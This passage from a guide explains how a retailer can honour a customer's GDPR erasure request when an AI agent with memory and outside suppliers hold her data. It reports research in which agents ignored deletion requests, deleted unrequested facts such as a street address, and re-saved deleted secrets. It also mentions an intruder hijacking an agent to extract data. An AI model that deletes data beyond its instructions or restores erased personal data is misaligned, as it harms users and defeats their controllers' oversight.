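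An employee might tell the agent to forget Ana. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 135 such requests on six memory systems, using up to three AI models, and on two of the models without a separate memory. The best combination fully satisfied two of the 135 requests, and most satisfied none. The test was strict, since a system had to remove the information, resist attempts to extract it, keep unrelated facts and still be able to learn new ones. But several systems had no way to delete anything during a conversation, and one stored the request as just another message. Another deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

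The retailer should therefore delete notes with an ordinary program that searches the memory by record number, and check the result in the stored files. Asking the agent afterwards what it knows about Ana is a poor check, because it may fail to give information that can still be worked out from its memory. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted the message that revealed a secret, along with everything derived from it. In one type of memory system, the assistant could then answer only 17% to 29% of questions about the secrets, depending on the model. When the researchers gave the same models the related records still in the memory, the models worked out at least 97% of the answers. An automated check can also mislead. In one case, Saleh and colleagues found that 77 of 104 replies contained the secret, but their scoring program counted no disclosures because the replies weren't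 in the expected format.

In all the systems Zhang and colleagues tested, the models could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets from other records, and 39% to 76% after ten further deletions chosen by a model. These figures don't show how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers had planted several clues to each secret. Ana's request is also easier to meet than a request to forget one fact about a person and remember the rest, because if the retailer deletes every record about her, most of the clues disappear too. The remaining clues are likely to be in other people's records, such as the neighbour's note about leaving parcels with her.

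After the retailer deletes Ana's notes, the agent can store her data again if it finds a copy elsewhere. In one experiment by Saleh and colleagues, agents that had revealed a deleted secret were sometimes allowed to save their answer. With one model, allowing this raised the number of agents that could repeat the secret in a later session from 64 to 76 out of 76. A filter on new notes can stop the agent from saving the data again, but it doesn't remove data already in memory.

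Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of several AI assistants and found that users could often view and delete saved memories but could rarely see what the assistant had derived from them. A retailer that buys a ready-made agent should ask about this before signing. The survey also cites a benchmark in which changes to one entry seldom reached the entries that depended on it, with success rates of 3% and 1% on two tests.

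### Which company has to act

Ana needs to send her request only to the retailer. The retailer's duties regarding each outside service then depend on that service's role, and the AEPD advises working them out as if an employee, rather than an agent, had used the service.

A service has no role under data protection law if it receives no personal data and can't link the query to anyone. If the merge agent only checks whether a street exists in a certain town, the address-checking service receives nothing about Ana and has nothing to erase. If the agent sends her name and full address, the service handles personal data for the retailer and is normally a processor. OpenAI is normally a processor too when its model compares the two customer records.

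Article 28 of the GDPR requires the retailer to have a contract with each processor. Under that contract, the processor must follow the retailer's documented instructions, help it answer requests from customers, and delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or member state law requires the processor to keep the data. The processor must pass the same duties on to any subcontractor that handles the data. The retailer can therefore instruct a processor to delete Ana's data on day 10, but it must check beforehand that the processor can do so.

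Some recipients are controllers themselves. The AEPD gives the example of an insurer that receives a patient's treatment costs from a clinic's agent. The courier is probably a controller too if it decides for itself how long to keep delivery records, for instance to answer claims about lost parcels. In that case, the retailer can't order the courier to delete its records. But Article 19 requires the retailer to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The courier must then decide whether it has grounds to keep the record. Ana can also ask the courier directly to delete it, and the retailer must tell her who received her data if she asks.

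Article 19 also covers corrections and restrictions that a customer requests. When Bram disputes his address on day 25 and has it restricted, the retailer must tell the courier about the restriction.

To do any of this, the retailer has to know where its agent sent the data. The AEPD expects a controller to document these flows and identify each outside company and its role. That is difficult if the agent chooses its own tools, and the AEPD warns that an agent could even enter into contracts or give consent on someone's behalf. The retailer can limit the agent to an approved list of services and log each call with the date, the service and the record number, so that it knows which companies to notify.

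### What the model provider keeps

A model provider may receive more data about a customer than any other supplier does. The AEPD notes that when a company uses one model for several tasks, the model's logs bring together personal data from all of them. If the retailer uses the same model to merge records, handle complaints and assess credit, the provider's log could contain more information about Ana than any single database at the retailer.

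OpenAI says in its terms for business developers that it keeps logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect misuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The 2025 court order on ChatGPT logs showed that the legal exception matters in practice. OpenAI does not train its models on this data unless the customer opts in, so Ana's address shouldn't end up in a future model this way.

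Anything the agent deliberately stores with OpenAI can last much longer. OpenAI keeps hosted-agent data, stored conversations and search indexes until the customer deletes them. A deleted search index stays on its servers for another 30 days.

Customers can apply for "zero data retention", which keeps their prompts and responses out of the misuse logs. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and the setting doesn't cover hosted agents, stored conversations or search indexes. The retailer could use it for the merge agent, which runs on its own servers and sends the model one request at a time. Even then, "zero" has exceptions:

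- OpenAI may hold encrypted data from a request for up to 24 hours to speed up later ones.
- It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, so that a person can review them.
- It can withdraw the setting for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. Depending on the arrangement, it then keeps the content in encrypted form, or keeps what its software flags as a possible violation and lets staff read it.
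- If the agent uses an outside tool through OpenAI's service, the tool's operator applies its own retention policy.

It is debatable whether OpenAI is still a processor when it keeps prompts to enforce its own rules. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, and the AEPD lists security and model retraining among the purposes for which a supplier may use data on its own account. If OpenAI is a controller for these logs, the retailer needs a legal basis for giving it the data, and Ana can ask OpenAI to erase the logs. If OpenAI is a processor, the retailer must be able to justify keeping the logs for 30 days as if they were its own. Either way, the retailer should tell customers that the logs exist.

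### Turning off a supplier's logs without losing the evidence

The AEPD includes a selective no-log policy among its measures for controlling an agent's memory. It also wants agents' actions to be traceable and, where necessary, reversible. A company that turned off every log could not investigate a faulty merge.

The retailer can resolve most of this conflict by keeping the records itself. It doesn't need OpenAI's logs to reverse the merge, because the before-images are in its own undo store. To find out why the model confused two customers, staff need the agent's prompts and the model's responses. The retailer can save these in a log for the merge job, with references to the customer records instead of names and addresses, and delete them on its own schedule. It then has one log to search when Ana asks for erasure, and it can use zero retention for the supplier's copy.

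The company shouldn't rely on the supplier's logs for an inquiry. OpenAI keeps its misuse logs for its own enforcement and may delete them within 30 days. It also offers separate audit logs, which zero retention doesn't affect, but according to OpenAI these record administrative changes, such as who created an access key, not the content of requests. They could show who gave the agent access to the model, but not why the agent merged Ana's record with a stranger's.

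This arrangement has drawbacks. As with any log that holds only references, staff may be unable to repeat the model's decision about Ana after day 10. A supplier with no logs may also miss misuse that is visible only across many requests, such as an intruder taking over the agent and extracting customer data a little at a time. The retailer would have to watch for this itself.

The litigation hold from day 25 also covers the agent's notes about Ellen and any relevant conversations stored with a supplier, so the retailer must save these before it changes a supplier's retention setting.

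### What the retailer can truthfully tell Ana

The letter that the retailer planned to send Ana on day 12 covers only its own database and backups, and leaves out the agent's memory and the other companies. Assuming that the retailer uses OpenAI's ordinary 30-day logs and backs up the agent's memory every night, it could give her this information:

| Where her data went | What the retailer does on day 10 | What it can tell her |
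|---|---|---|
| Agent's note, summary and search index | Deletes them and has the summary rewritten without her | Deleted, with copies in closed backups until day 40 |
| OpenAI's misuse logs | Stops the agent from sending her data | Normally gone by day 40, but OpenAI may keep them longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it |
| Search index on OpenAI's servers, if the agent uses one | Deletes her entries and any index it no longer needs | Normally gone by day 40 |
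| Courier's delivery record | Tells the courier about the erasure | The courier decides what it may keep, and she can contact it directly |
| Address-checking service | Nothing, if the agent sent only a street and town | The service received no data about her |

The retailer should say that it has deleted every copy it found, and explain where it looked. "We have deleted everything" would be false even if every supplier cooperated, because the retailer still holds her request, its reply and the entry on the erasure list. It may also have to keep an invoice.

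If Ana asks on day 41 whether her data are gone, the retailer can confirm that its backups have expired. Unless OpenAI has confirmed that it deleted her data from its logs, the retailer can tell her only what OpenAI's terms say about deletion. If an employee finds an old note about her in the agent's memory on day 50, the retailer should delete it, check whether the agent has used it since day 10, and tell her that its earlier answer was wrong.
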